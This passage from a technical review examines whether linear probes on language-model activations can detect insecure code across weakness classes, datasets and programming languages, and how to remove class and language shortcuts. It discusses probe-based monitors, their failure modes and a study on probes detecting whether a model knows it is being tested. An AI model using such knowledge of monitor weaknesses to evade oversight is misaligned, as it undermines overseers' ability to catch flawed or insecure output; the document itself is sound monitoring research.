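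The table shows each probe's AUC on test functions from SVEN, followed by its paired win-rates on PatchEval in percent.

| Model | SVEN, AUC | Seen classes (169) | Unseen classes (234) | Unseen, one function changed (147) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.846 | 75.9 | 66.4 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.821 | 79.8 | 69.4 | 66.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 0.844 | 64.5 | 61.6 | 60.8 |
| Devstral-Small | 0.771 | 67.1 | 64.7 | 66.9 |
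| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.787 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 63.4 |

Every win-rate on unseen classes is above 50% by more than chance would explain, though for the single-function cases the 95% intervals start as low as 52.7%. The five results are not fully independent, because all five probes used the same training pairs and the same vulnerabilities.

Seen and unseen classes should be compared on the full sets, since the seen set also includes patches to several functions. The average win-rate is 70.7% for seen classes and 65.8% for unseen ones, so unseen classes keep about three quarters of the margin over guessing. The gap is 9.5 and 10.4 points for the two Qwen models, which is larger than sampling error would easily produce. It is 2 to 3 points for DeepSeek and Devstral, and Llama has no gap.

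For some models, the change of dataset seems to matter more than the change of class. If the scores of a function's two versions are positively correlated, the paired win-rate should be at least as high as the AUC under the normal approximation used earlier. DeepSeek's probe should therefore win at least 84% of pairs on SVEN. On PatchEval, it wins 64.5% for the same four classes and 61.6% for the others. Llama's probe falls from at least 79% on SVEN to 66% on the same classes in PatchEval, with no further drop on the new classes. For Qwen 14B, most of the visible loss comes with the new classes, and for Qwen 7B the loss splits about evenly between the new dataset and the new classes. A researcher who compared SVEN directly with PatchEval's unseen classes would have attributed the whole loss to the new classes.

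Wiryadi also asked the models whether each function was vulnerable. They gave the same answer for both versions in 72–97% of the single-function cases. The probability a model assigns to "yes" can still rank the two versions, but this ranking was correct in at most 58% of cases. The probe did better for every model and every prompt, but its lead over prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant for only one of the five models.

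It is harder to tell how much of this supports a single signal of insecurity, because Wiryadi uses one fixed split and doesn't report results for each unseen class. All four training classes involve untrusted input, and the rule for unseen classes excludes only those exact labels. A flaw labelled CWE-77 would therefore count as unseen, even though that general class includes the command injection in the training data. If half of the 147 vulnerabilities were closely related to the training classes, and the probe won 75% of those and performed at chance on the rest, its overall win-rate would be 62.5%, well within the reported range.

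Wiryadi's result also lacks a text-only baseline. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's C and C++ experiments, simple token counts ordered 64% of length-matched pairs correctly. The training data included the same kinds of flaw as the test pairs, so token counts might do worse on new kinds, but 64% is uncomfortably close to Wiryadi's figure.

A win-rate of 64% is also a poor guide to how well the probe classifies a function when there is no fixed version to compare it with. If the scores of the vulnerable and fixed versions correlate as strongly as the C results imply (0.89), a 64% win-rate corresponds to an AUC of only about 0.55, and a monitor that relied on this probe for unfamiliar flaws would do little better than chance.

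### Transfer between families of C vulnerabilities

Melo and colleagues report much better transfer, and they tested it between whole families of flaws. Using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they computed a separate vulnerability direction for each of four families of C flaws: memory safety, injection, resource leaks and information disclosure. They then checked how often each direction ranked the vulnerable version of a function above the fixed version in the other three families.

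On average, a direction from one family correctly ordered 83.9% of the pairs in another family. For example, the direction for buffer overflows correctly ordered 80.0% of the resource-leak pairs. Transfer was weaker for injection, at 70–75%. The average may be slightly too high, because it can't reach 83.9% if three of the twelve combinations are at 75% or less, one is at 80.0% and none is above 87%.

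When the training data include all four families, a single direction orders 87–88% of all pairs correctly, and injection pairs do about as well as the rest. Leaving injection out of training therefore lowers its win-rate by roughly 12 to 18 points, while leaving out one of the other families lowers that family's win-rate by only a few. Part of the loss comes from averaging over all layers, including the last one, where the signal is weak. Assuming equally strong signals, these win-rates correspond to a cosine similarity of roughly 0.85 between the directions for most families and 0.5 for injection. Overall, the directions are far from identical, but even further from unrelated.

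A direction that responded to patching in general could produce the same result, as it could for the win-rates within pairs. The weaker transfer to injection doesn't rule this out, because patches for injection may look different from patches for memory errors and leaks. In C, the latter often add a few lines that check a length or free a buffer. Transfer between families might therefore depend more on similar patches than on a shared representation of danger.

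The gap between 84% here and 66% in Wiryadi's data is less of a conflict than it seems. All four C families come from the same dataset, so the test here applies a direction to a new kind of flaw but not to code collected and cleaned differently. For three of Wiryadi's five models, the new dataset seems to be a harder test than the new kind of flaw.

### Nine probes for nine classes

*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* trains nine probes, one per weakness class, but never tests a probe on a class other than its own. Its results therefore do not settle whether models carry one signal or many.

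Each class also appears to have been tested on only ten functions, five vulnerable and five secure. Every accuracy for a single class is a multiple of 0.1, and the F1 scores (a measure that combines missed flaws and false alarms) all fit that split. An accuracy of 80% on ten functions has a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 97%, so differences between individual classes mean almost nothing. Groups of classes are somewhat more informative. For the two larger models, the four mostly Python classes average 88–93%, and the five mostly C classes average 66–74%.

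These probes were also unusual in that the model's input included a description of the weakness class and four labelled examples, two vulnerable and two secure, before the code. With the 7-billion-parameter model, leaving out the examples reduced average accuracy from 79% to 68%. The probes may therefore depend on the model being told which flaw to look for. If so, separate results for each class provide little evidence about how the model represents insecurity when the input doesn't name the flaw.

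One experiment bears indirectly on the question. The researchers reversed all nine correction vectors and added them up to make a model write less secure code. The sum of nine vectors of equal length is nine times as long as one of them if they all point the same way, but only three times as long if they are at right angles to each other. With vectors based on average differences, the share of secure programs fell by 5.0 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, 1.3 for the 7-billion and 0.7 for the 14-billion. The researchers guess that the vectors partly cancelled each other, which would require them to point in different directions, but it is just as possible that the vectors have little influence on what the model writes. The cosine similarities between the nine vectors, which take seconds to compute, would have answered the question directly.

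### What a failure on an unseen class shows

A probe can fail to transfer to a left-out weakness class because it learned a shortcut, because the signals are specific to each class, or because there was too little data. A change of dataset can also cause this, and its effect can be large enough to hide the other causes.

Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned detectors can lose accuracy outside the dataset they were trained on. They built BenchVul, a benchmark with 50 vulnerable functions and 50 fixes for each of the 25 weakness classes that MITRE ranks as most dangerous. After training on part of BigVul, the code model UniXcoder was 77.6% accurate on other parts of BigVul but only 51.9% accurate on BenchVul. When it was trained on CVEfixes instead, its accuracy was 71.3% on CVEfixes and 60.7% on BenchVul.

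These classes were not held out of training. BigVul consists largely of memory errors, yet the detector trained on it scored between 49% and 61% on every class in BenchVul, including memory errors. It scored only 55.2% on the C and C++ functions alone, so the change of language explains little of the poor performance. If someone had removed one class from BigVul before training and then tested the detector on that class in BenchVul, the low score would have looked like a failure to generalise to a new kind of flaw, even though the detector also failed on kinds it had been trained on.

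BenchVul also provides some evidence about classes with few real samples. Hard-coded credentials (CWE-798) had only 21 samples in seven public datasets combined, and a detector trained on TitanVul, a cleaned-up combination of those datasets, scored 60% on this class. Li and colleagues then added 100 synthetic vulnerable samples for each class, and the score rose to 83%. However, the same procedure had also generated samples for the benchmark. Since only 21 real samples were available, at least 29 of the benchmark's 50 vulnerable functions for this class must be synthetic. The procedure also has a language model add comments explaining the repair to each fixed version, and a detector could learn to look for those comments unless someone removed them. The improvement may therefore be partly due to training on the same style of generated code.

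For probes, the effect of scarce data can be estimated. Suppose a probe uses the difference between the average insecure activation and the average secure one, each computed from n samples with p numbers per activation. Errors in the two averages tilt the probe away from the true direction d, and the expected cosine similarity between the two is roughly

|d| / √(|d|² + 2pσ²/n)

If a class's signal would give an AUC of 0.80 with unlimited data, a probe with 75 samples of each label and 4,096 numbers per activation would reach only 0.54. Compressing the activations to 50 numbers without losing the signal would raise this to 0.73. The 0.54 estimate is too pessimistic because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, but it shows that a probe can score near chance even when the signal is strong.

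Training a second probe on the held-out class, as suggested earlier, helps distinguish between some of these explanations. Researchers can distinguish between more of them by also increasing the second probe's training data step by step and computing the original probe's within-cell AUC on new samples from its own training classes. The table applies when the original probe scored about 0.5 on the held-out class and all the data come from the same source.

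| Original probe on its training classes | New probe trained on the held-out class | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.5 | Well above 0.5 | The original probe learned a shortcut and missed a signal that was there |
| Well above 0.5 | Well above 0.5 | The signal is specific to certain classes |
| Any | About 0.5, but rising as data are added | Too little data to decide |
| Well above 0.5 | About 0.5, and flat | The activations carry no usable signal for this class, or its labels are poor |
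| About 0.5 | About 0.5, and flat | No usable signal anywhere, so any high pooled AUC came from a shortcut |

The "shortcut" row has an exception, because a single probe trained on many classes with unrelated directions also scores close to 0.5 on those classes. Training separate probes for a few of the classes would reveal this, since each would score much higher than the single probe.

Successful transfer also needs a check, which the researcher can do by shuffling the labels within each training class. This keeps each class's insecure rate but removes any other relation between the code and its label. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still learn which classes are usually insecure, but not what makes code insecure. Over repeated shuffles, its average AUC on the held-out class should be 0.5. If the average is clearly higher, shared prompts or some other leak is raising it, and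 the original result is too high as well.

### The missing test on model-written code

Yan and Yao's five per-class probes are most of what a first test on model-written code would need. Running each probe on the other four classes would give 20 transfer scores without generating new code. Sternfeld and colleagues could do the same with their probes for CWEval tasks, but with the combined label, successful transfer might show only that broken code looks similar across classes.

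A full leave-one-CWE-out test would take more data, mainly because some classes have a lopsided mix of secure and insecure samples. With 100 insecure and 100 secure samples in the held-out class, an AUC of 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.04, which is small enough to distinguish it from chance. But models passed only 12% of Veracode's log-injection tasks, so collecting 100 secure samples for that class would take more than 800 completions.

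## Does the signal carry over to other programming languages?

The signal may carry over, but nobody appears to have tested this directly by training a security probe on one language and testing it on the same weakness classes in another. The closest evidence is that the average difference between secure and insecure code points in a similar direction for Python, C++ and Java. Probes for a simpler property, the type of a variable, do transfer between Java and Python, though sometimes much better one way than the other.

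### The train-by-test matrix

The direct test needs several languages and a set of weakness classes that occur in all of them.

1. Collect the same number of insecure and secure samples for every combination of class and language.
2. Split the data by project or task, and keep all translations of a task on the same side.
3. Train one probe per language, and choose its layer and other settings using only that language.
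4. Run every probe on the test samples of every language, and compute the within-cell AUC.
5. Enter the results in a table with a row for each training language and a column for each test language.

Translations matter in step 2 because a probe can learn that a particular task usually leads to insecure code in Python, then rank the Go version as more likely to be insecure without detecting anything about the Go code.

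An invented result for two languages might look like this.

| Trained on | Tested on Python | Tested on Java |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Java | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The Python probe scores 0.66 on Java, close to the 0.68 of a probe trained on Java itself. The fair comparison is within a column, where the test samples are the same and only the training language differs. By that measure, the Python probe keeps 0.16 of the Java probe's 0.18 above chance, or 89%. It scores lower on Java than on Python, where it reaches 0.80, mostly because the Java samples are harder.

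A probe trained on a single language can't have learned language as a shortcut, because language never varied in its training data. It could still have learned weakness class, which is why step 4 uses within-cell AUC.

### Most datasets change the language and the flaw together

Memory-safety flaws occur mostly in C and C++, while the flaws in Python datasets are largely injection flaws. Training a probe on Python and testing it on C therefore tends to change the weakness class as well as the language. SVEN, the dataset Wiryadi used for training, is an example. The table shows how many functions *Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) reports for each class, half vulnerable and half fixed.

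| Weakness class | Python | C and C++ | Average lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 408 | 0 | 18 |
| Command injection | 204 | 8 | 29 |
| Cross-site scripting | 82 | 18 | 33 |
| Path traversal | 66 | 48 | 59 |
| Out-of-bounds read | 0 | 290 | 188 |
| Null pointer dereference | 0 | 156 | 174 |
| Use after free | 0 | 128 | 112 |
| Out-of-bounds write | 0 | 112 | 199 |
| Integer overflow | 0 | 86 | 128 |

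Of the 846 C and C++ functions, 772 (91%) belong to classes with no Python samples. A probe trained on the Python functions would mostly be tested on kinds of flaws absent from its training data, in functions several times as long. The data sources also differ. He and Vechev used two mostly C and C++ collections built from public vulnerability records, and one built by searching GitHub for Python commits. They checked the commits by hand, which reduces differences in quality but not in the kind of project.

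Restricting the test to the three shared classes leaves 37 pairs in C and C++. A probe would have to rank at least 25 of them (68%) correctly for the result to differ significantly from guessing. That threshold is higher than any of Wiryadi's win-rates on single-function Python fixes from unseen classes.

The chance-level scores on C and C++ classes in Wiryadi's early runs are hard to interpret because they could come from the language, the sample size or the type of weakness. If the probes had been trained on Python, all three would have changed at once. If they had been trained on the C and C++ classes, the sample size would depend on how Wiryadi grouped them. The five classes found only in C and C++ have 772 functions together, nearly as many as the 834 in the four classes with substantial Python coverage, but each has between 86 and 290.

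The weak signal that Melo and colleagues found in C could easily disappear with a quarter of their data, so Wiryadi's result is poor evidence that probes can't work in C. To isolate the cause, a researcher could cut the Python training data to the same size as the C data and compare path traversal in the two languages. SVEN has only 24 path traversal pairs in C and C++, too few for this comparison.

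Even with more data, transfer to Python couldn't be tested for out-of-bounds writes, because ordinary Python code can't write past the end of a list. Transfer for memory flaws like this has to be tested between languages such as C and C++, which SVEN groups together.

CWEval is much closer to a crossed design. ARiSE Lab's *CWEval-bench* describes a core set with 25 tasks in Python, 23 in JavaScript, 21 in C++ and 20 in C, and Sternfeld and colleagues give 19 for Go. The tasks for which they trained probes include:

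- SQL, command, XPath, log and header injection, cross-site scripting, path traversal and server-side request forgery
- weak AES, RSA and DSA encryption or keys, predictable salts and predictable initialization vectors
- unsafe temporary files, loose file permissions, resource exhaustion and slow regular expressions.

The languages appear to share most of this list. If the 25 Python tasks cover every kind of task in the core set, each kind exists in about four of the five languages on average, and any two languages share at least 14 kinds.

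The benchmark has 119 tasks, and the 11 outside the core set all seem to be in C. In Sternfeld and colleagues' analysis of two additional models, every pass rate in C is a multiple of 1/31, which fits 20 core tasks plus 11 others. Those 11 probably involve flaws that the other languages mostly don't have.

CWEval's labels also suit a cross-language test. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of the security of code written by successive models, uses the benchmark partly because code fails the security test only if it behaves insecurely under an attack. The standard is therefore much the same in Go as in Python. Static analysers are less consistent across languages. GitHub's *CodeQL full CWE coverage* lists separate queries for each language, so a Python label and a C++ label for the same class can come from different rules. A probe that had learned the Python rule would then lose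 accuracy in C++ even if it detected the same flaw in both.

The main drawback is that there is only about one task for each class in each language, so a probe could be trained on at most 25 Python tasks, however many completions the researcher sampled.

### Similar directions in Python, C++ and Java

Wendlinger and colleagues compared languages without training a probe. They used a synthetic dataset with more than 400 pairs of vulnerable and corrected snippets per language. For each pair, they gave a model both snippets, labelled (A) and (B), and asked it to choose one. They then appended each answer in turn and recorded the activation at that point. The security vector for a language is the average activation after the secure answer minus the average after the insecure one.

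The table gives the cosine similarities between these vectors at layer 15. The last column compares the Python security vector with a vector for functional correctness, built from working Python programs and copies with subtle bugs.

| Model | Python–C++ | Python–Java | C++–Java | Security–correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
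| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| CodeLlama | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| StarCoder2 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.30 |

These cosines are high, since two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions would nearly always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero. Python's vector is closer to that of C++ than to that of Java in every model, even though C++ has the most memory flaws. The vectors therefore seem to reflect something broader than particular weakness classes.

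It is less certain that the vectors share a security signal, because the shared prompt format could produce part of their similarity. The prompt's wording cancels out because it is the same before the secure and the insecure answer. The answer letter cancels only if the secure snippet is (A) exactly half the time. Wendlinger and colleagues shuffled the order at random, and with 50 pairs the typical imbalance leaves about 14% of the difference between the letters in the vector. That could matter because they found that the chosen letter accounts for the largest variation in the activations. If they used the same shuffle for every language, the leftover would also be the same and would raise the cosines between languages.

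One of their comparisons suggests that the format is not the main explanation. Hallucination vectors from earlier work, which used the same two-answer format, have cosines between −0.13 and −0.31 with the Python security vector. If the format dominated, these cosines would be strongly positive.

A more serious concern is that the snippets all come from one synthetic dataset, and the corrected versions may share features such as extra checks, explanatory comments or greater length. A model might represent how careful a snippet looks in the same way for every language. Wendlinger and colleagues suspect that length affects the Java vector, because the two versions of a Java snippet differ by about 159 characters on average.

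They also built Python vectors from two other datasets, so we can compare the effect of changing the dataset with the effect of changing the language. In Llama 3.1 at layer 15, Python vectors from different datasets have cosines of 0.58 to 0.75, lower than the 0.85 between Python and C++ within one dataset. In that model, the dataset affects the direction at least as much as the language does. In StarCoder2, Python vectors from different datasets have cosines of 0.92 to 0.95, so its similarity between languages is harder to attribute to one dataset's style.

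Wendlinger and colleagues then added the Python vector to models' activations to make them write safer code in all languages. On CWEval, the share of Llama 3.1's programs that were both functional and secure rose from 13.6% to 16.8%. They don't report the gain by language, but some of it probably came from languages other than Python. Python makes up less than a quarter of the core tasks, so its rate would have had to rise by about 14 points to account for the whole gain. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Python problems alone improved security across languages in all four models they tested. Both results concern the code models write, which can become safer in a new language even if a probe fails there.

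### Why a probe can fail when the directions agree

A probe's weights usually don't point along the average difference between insecure and secure code, because logistic regression gives less weight to numbers that vary a lot for other reasons. This variation can differ between languages. When Yan and Yao tried steering with each direction, the probe's weights did worse than the average difference for every weakness class.

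A probe can transfer poorly between languages even when insecure code shifts activations in the same direction in both. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and insecure code raises both by 1 in Python and in Java, so that the directions have a cosine of exactly 1. In Python, the first number has a standard deviation of 3 and the second of 0.5. In Java, the standard deviations are reversed. The best linear probe for Python relies almost entirely on the second number and reaches an AUC of 0.92. In Java, that number is mostly noise, so the same probe reaches 0.60, while a probe trained on Java would reach 0.92.

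If the noise were equal in all directions and languages, a probe with an AUC of 0.80 in one language would score between 0.69 and 0.79 in another, based on the lowest and highest cosines in the table. This range is only a reasonable guess at what the transfer test would find for code from the same dataset.

The model's task was also easier than a probe's because the model saw the secure and insecure snippets side by side, whereas a monitor usually has to score one function on its own. In human-written C, performance was far better when comparing two versions than when judging one.

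### Variable types transfer between Java and Python

In *TypeProbe*, Gorgone and Carcassi (2026) tested every combination of training and test language, but for a different property. They generated 90,000 small programs in three forms: Java, Python with type annotations, and Python without them. The programs were equivalent in all three, but names and values were random in each, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising a shared variable name.

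In one task, the probe had to identify the type of the value passed to a function from eight options, such as an integer or a list of strings. The table shows its accuracy minus that of a probe trained on random labels, in percentage points. Random guessing is right 12.5% of the time, so a perfect probe would score about 87.5.

| Model | Trained on | Java | Annotated Python | Unannotated Python |
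|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | Java | 87 | 77 | 73 |
| CodeLlama | Annotated Python | 61 | 86 | 82 |
| CodeLlama | Unannotated Python | 47 | 83 | 84 |
| SantaCoder | Java | 87 | 68 | 64 |
| SantaCoder | Annotated Python | 48 | 86 | 73 |
| SantaCoder | Unannotated Python | 73 | 86 | 85 |

Every probe transfers far above chance. The most interesting result is from the probe trained on unannotated Python, which recovers many of the types in Java even though they never appear in its training text.

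However, the results are not symmetric. For CodeLlama, a probe trained on Java scores 73 on unannotated Python, while the reverse scores 47, and both probes use layer 16. The cosine between two directions is symmetric, so it can't show this difference. A security probe might likewise carry over well from Java to Python but badly in the other direction.

Transfer also depends on what the probe has to detect. On the harder task of predicting a function's return type, CodeLlama's Java probe scored only 4 on unannotated Python, against 44 for a probe trained on unannotated Python. Detecting insecurity is surely closer to this harder task, since insecurity often depends on how several parts of a function interact.

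Gorgone and Carcassi had advantages that security researchers lack, including equivalent programs in both languages, exact labels and tens of thousands of examples. When they gave variables misleading names, such as naming an integer after another type, CodeLlama's transfer score from unannotated Python to Java fell from 47 to 28. Security datasets rarely randomise names, and fixes in many languages use words such as "escape" or "validate". A probe could transfer by responding to those words, so the matrix should include a baseline that uses only word counts.

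### When the ranking transfers but the threshold does not

A probe can rank functions correctly in a new language and still mislabel many of them, because the change of language may shift every score by the same amount and move some across the threshold. In this invented example, each Java score is 1.5 higher than the corresponding Python score.

| Language | Scores of insecure functions | Scores of secure functions |
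|---|---|---|
| Python | 2.0, 1.2, 0.4 | −0.3, −1.0, −1.8 |
| Java | 3.5, 2.7, 1.9 | 1.2, 0.5, −0.3 |

The AUC is 1 in both languages. With a threshold of zero, the probe labels all six Python functions correctly, but it flags two of the three secure Java functions as insecure. A threshold of 1.5 would correct both errors.

With a more realistic AUC of 0.80 and normally distributed scores, a threshold halfway between the two groups catches 72% of insecure functions and wrongly flags 28% of secure ones. If a new language raises every score by one standard deviation, the probe catches 94% but wrongly flags 66%. If it lowers every score by as much, the probe catches only 34%. The AUC is still 0.80 in both cases, so a researcher who reported only accuracy could wrongly conclude that the signal doesn't carry over.

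*TypeProbe* may have a version of this problem. When Gorgone and Carcassi applied CodeLlama's probes to another language, the probes predicted "integer" too often. A constant that favours one type would have this effect. Because the paper's scores are based on accuracy, such constants may cause some of the apparent drop in performance between languages. Measuring AUC for each type would show how much.

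Paired win-rates cannot show a shift in threshold between languages, because a constant added to the scores of both a function and its fix cancels out when the two are compared. Wiryadi describes turning the paired signal into a detector with an absolute threshold as the main step towards deployment. That step would have to be repeated, or at least checked, for every language.

The simplest correction is to subtract each language's average score, which needs no labels. But this works only if the languages have similar shares of insecure code. If 70% of the Java samples and 30% of the Python samples are insecure, the Java average should be higher. For a probe with an AUC of 0.80, subtracting the averages would then wrongly lower the Java scores relative to the Python scores by about half a standard deviation. A safer method is to collect functions in the new language that are known to be secure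 and set the threshold so that the probe flags a chosen share of them, for example 10%. With 100 such functions, the true false-alarm rate would usually be within about six percentage points of the target.

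## Should a probe be balanced against class and language or allowed to use them?

Whether to balance a probe depends on its purpose. A researcher who wants to show that a model represents insecurity should balance the training data so that neither weakness class nor language predicts the label. A reviewer who wants to find as many flaws as possible in limited time should let the probe use both. The reviewer can still start with a balanced probe and add the insecure rates for each class and language back to its output afterwards.

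### "Stratified" data can keep the whole shortcut

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 completions from each of four weakness classes, all in one language, with the insecure rates from Veracode's July report: 17% for SQL injection, 13% for cryptography, 85% for cross-site scripting and 88% for log injection. As before, predicting from class alone gives an AUC of 0.87.

Researchers often call such data "stratified", but the word has several meanings. A split stratified by label gives the training and test sets the same overall share of insecure code, here 51%. A split stratified by cell and label also matches the share within each cell. For example, it puts 704 of the 880 insecure log-injection samples and 96 of the 120 secure ones in the training set, and the remaining 176 and 24 in the test set. Both sets then have an 88% insecure rate for log injection, so whatever the probe learns about log injection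 as a class is just as useful on the test set.

Stratified sampling can also mean drawing the same number of samples from each cell, which equalises cell sizes but not insecure rates. Melo and colleagues use "pair-stratified" to mean keeping a function and its fix in the same fold. Removing the shortcut requires the same insecure rate in every cell, usually 50%.

Sample weights can be just as misleading. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, balances its probes' training by label alone. This would change nothing in the invented dataset of deserialization and certificate-validation code, which already has 100 insecure and 100 secure samples, so predicting from class alone would still score 0.80. *PRISM* (2026), which probes models that call external tools, gives every scenario the same total weight and divides it equally among languages. That stops large scenarios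 from dominating, but one scenario can still have far more unsafe responses than another.

### Five ways to remove the shortcut

Let n₁ and n₀ be the numbers of insecure and secure samples in a cell. The table shows each method applied to the dataset of 4,000.

| Method | Rule | Cost in the example | Needs the class of new code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsampling | Keep min(n₁, n₀) samples of each label in each cell | 1,140 samples remain | No |
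| Reweighting | Weight each sample by 1/n(label, cell) | About as precise as 1,900 equally weighted samples | No |
| More completions | Draw m/r completions to get m samples of a label with share r | About 14,300 completions for 4,000 balanced samples | No |
| Confound regression | Subtract the cell's average activation | No samples lost | Yes |
| Concept erasure | Remove the directions that separate the cells' averages | Up to 3 of 4,096 directions | No |

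### Subsampling and reweighting

Subsampling keeps 170 samples of each label for SQL injection, 130 for cryptography, 150 for cross-site scripting and 120 for log injection. This leaves 1,140 samples across the two labels and discards more than 70% of the data. Different random draws also give different probes. To address this, a researcher can repeat the draw and average the results, as the brain-imaging study *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* did with 100 balanced subsets.

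Reweighting uses every sample. Weighting each sample by 1/n(label, cell) gives the insecure samples in a cell a total weight of 1, and the secure ones the same. The first training step follows the average difference between insecure and secure activations, and reweighting removes the class term from that difference. For deserialization and certificate validation, the difference changes from 0.6(a_D − a_C) + 0.8d_D + 0.2d_C to ½d_D + ½d_C.

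The weights can become extreme in lopsided cells. If a cell has 98 insecure samples and 2 secure ones, each secure sample counts 49 times as much as an insecure one, and if one of those two is mislabeled, half of the cell's secure evidence is wrong. Neither method can balance a cell that has only one label.

Reweighting also stops working when the probe can fit the training data perfectly, as a probe with 4,096 weights usually can with 4,000 samples. Training can then push every sample's error towards zero, so the sample weights have little effect on the final direction. The remedies, as for per-cell probes, are a strong penalty on large probe weights or a smaller input.

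Cross-validation can also undo the balance. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017) warn in *The same analysis approach* that designs balanced overall can produce inflated or below-chance scores under cross-validation. Suppose a cell has 120 samples of each label and a random test fold gets 29 insecure and 19 secure. The training folds keep 91 insecure and 101 secure, so the probe learns that code in this cell is more often secure, but in the test fold it is more often insecure. Putting 24 of each label in every fold avoids this.

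Görgen and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on the variables that should have no effect. Here, that means training the probe on class and language alone, with the same folds and weights. An AUC clearly different from 0.5 means the balancing has failed.

### When balancing removes the hard cases

In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) found that balancing by discarding samples can make a classifier look better than it is. They used brain scans from 217 participants to predict whether each was a man or a woman. To break the link between brain size and sex, they discarded 40% to 46% of the participants, depending on the type of scan. For many settings the classifier's score rose, although it should have fallen because brain size alone was a good predictor.

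The discarded participants were harder to classify than the rest. In a simulated dataset that Snoek and colleagues chose because it shows the effect most clearly, the classifier got 75% of the discarded samples wrong and 20% of those they kept.

They conclude that balancing in general is bound to give optimistic results, which seems too strong for weakness classes. Brain size is continuous, so researchers have to choose which large and small brains to drop, and their choice can favour easy cases. In a cell with 880 insecure and 120 secure samples, researchers can discard 760 insecure ones at random. The remaining 120 are still typical of insecure code in that cell, so balancing should not raise the within-cell AUC.

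The bias can return if the choice isn't random, and one popular choice isn't. To control for the task, a researcher may keep only prompts that produced both secure and insecure code. If a prompt leads to insecure code with probability π, the chance that ten completions include both labels is

1 − π¹⁰ − (1 − π)¹⁰

This is nearly 100% for π = 0.5, 65% for π = 0.9 and 10% for π = 0.99. Suppose log injection has 80 prompts with π = 0.99 and 20 with π = 0.44, which gives the overall rate of 88%. About 28 prompts remain, and 20 of them come from the second group, which produced only a tenth of the insecure code.

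Matched pairs of answers to the same prompt, like those of Yan and Yao, can only come from borderline prompts, where the model sometimes gets security right and sometimes doesn't. It isn't clear whether this makes the probe's score too high or too low. The model may be choosing between secure and insecure code in a way a probe could detect, or the outcome may be chance between two nearly equal options. Either way, the result is weak evidence about prompts where models almost always write insecure code.

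### Drawing more completions

Drawing more completions avoids discarding data, but it takes more computation. Log injection alone needs about 4,200 of the 14,300 completions because so few of its completions are secure, and labelling them all takes additional work.

Examples with the rare label may also come from only a few prompts. If most of the secure log-injection code comes from tasks with a variable called "username", extra completions add more code with that variable, and the probe can learn the variable name. Capping the number of samples per prompt and label limits this, but the researcher then needs more prompts.

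Another option is to create the missing combinations. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) studies probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested or used for real. Test questions usually look like benchmark items and real requests look casual, so a probe can reach nearly 100% accuracy from format. The paper therefore adds casual-looking tests and benchmark-looking real requests, so that format no longer predicts the label. Rewriting a secure function to contain a flaw would do the same for code, but the rewriting style would have to be the same for both labels.

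### Subtracting the average of each class

Confound regression leaves the samples alone and changes the activations. The researcher predicts each of the 4,096 numbers from class and language, then subtracts the prediction. In matrix form, with activations X and a table C that records each sample's class and language,

B = (CᵀC)⁻¹CᵀX and X_corrected = X − CB

For categories like class and language, the prediction is a group average. C should have a column for every combination of the two, because separate columns for class and language would miss effects specific to a combination, such as SQL injection in Java.

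Snoek and colleagues found that this method can make scores too low, even below chance. This happened because they fitted the regression on the whole dataset, including the test samples. The deviations in a group then add up to zero, so if they lean one way in the training data, they must lean the other way in the test data. In simulated data with no signal, 1,000 features and a confound identical to the label, accuracy fell to 0%. Fitting the regression only on the training folds solved the problem, and in the 2019 journal version they recommend this method over the others they tested. In the brain data, scores fell from about 0.85 without any control to about 0.70, below the roughly 0.80 from brain size alone.

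For insecure code, there is a further problem that training folds don't fix. The average activation in cell g is a_g + p_g·d_g, where p_g is the cell's insecure rate. Subtracting it leaves

(y − p_g)·d_g + noise

Insecure log-injection code is left with 0.12d and secure cryptography code with −0.13d, so the gap between them is 0.25d instead of the full d that insecurity should produce. A probe that would otherwise rank the insecure code higher in 80% of such comparisons now does so in only 58%. Subtracting the midpoint between the cell's average insecure and average secure activation removes this error.

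The method also needs the weakness class of every new piece of code. The file extension gives the language, but in monitoring, the class is often unknown in advance, and the method has no average for a class missing from the training data.

When a probe is a neural network, regressing out a confound can even create a signal. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) tested the most extreme confound possible by regressing the label itself out of bank data. A small decision tree's AUC should have dropped to about 0.5, but it rose from 0.75 to 0.98. It still reached 0.98 after they shuffled the features, so the regression must have put information about the label into them. Regression shifts each group by a slightly different amount, and a nonlinear classifier can detect the shifts. All four kinds of nonlinear classifier they tried, including small neural networks, were affected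 on at least half of ten datasets. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) adds that the leak grows with the number of features, so activations with 4,096 features may be especially vulnerable.

### Erasing class from the activations

Concept erasure applies one fixed transformation to every activation, so it doesn't need to know the class of new code. If a single direction u of length 1 separates two classes, the simplest version is

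h′ = h − (u·h)u

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) gives any number of groups the same average activation while changing the activations as little as possible. Afterward, no linear probe can identify the group better than a constant guess. For K cells, this removes at most K − 1 directions. An older method, iterative nullspace projection, repeatedly trains a linear classifier for the concept and removes the direction the classifier uses.

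The methods differ in how much they remove. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested two of them on signals of whether a model's answer is correct. RLACE lowered the AUC from 0.77–0.94 to about 0.5 in all five models. Iterative projection left it at 0.58–0.75 after 32 rounds.

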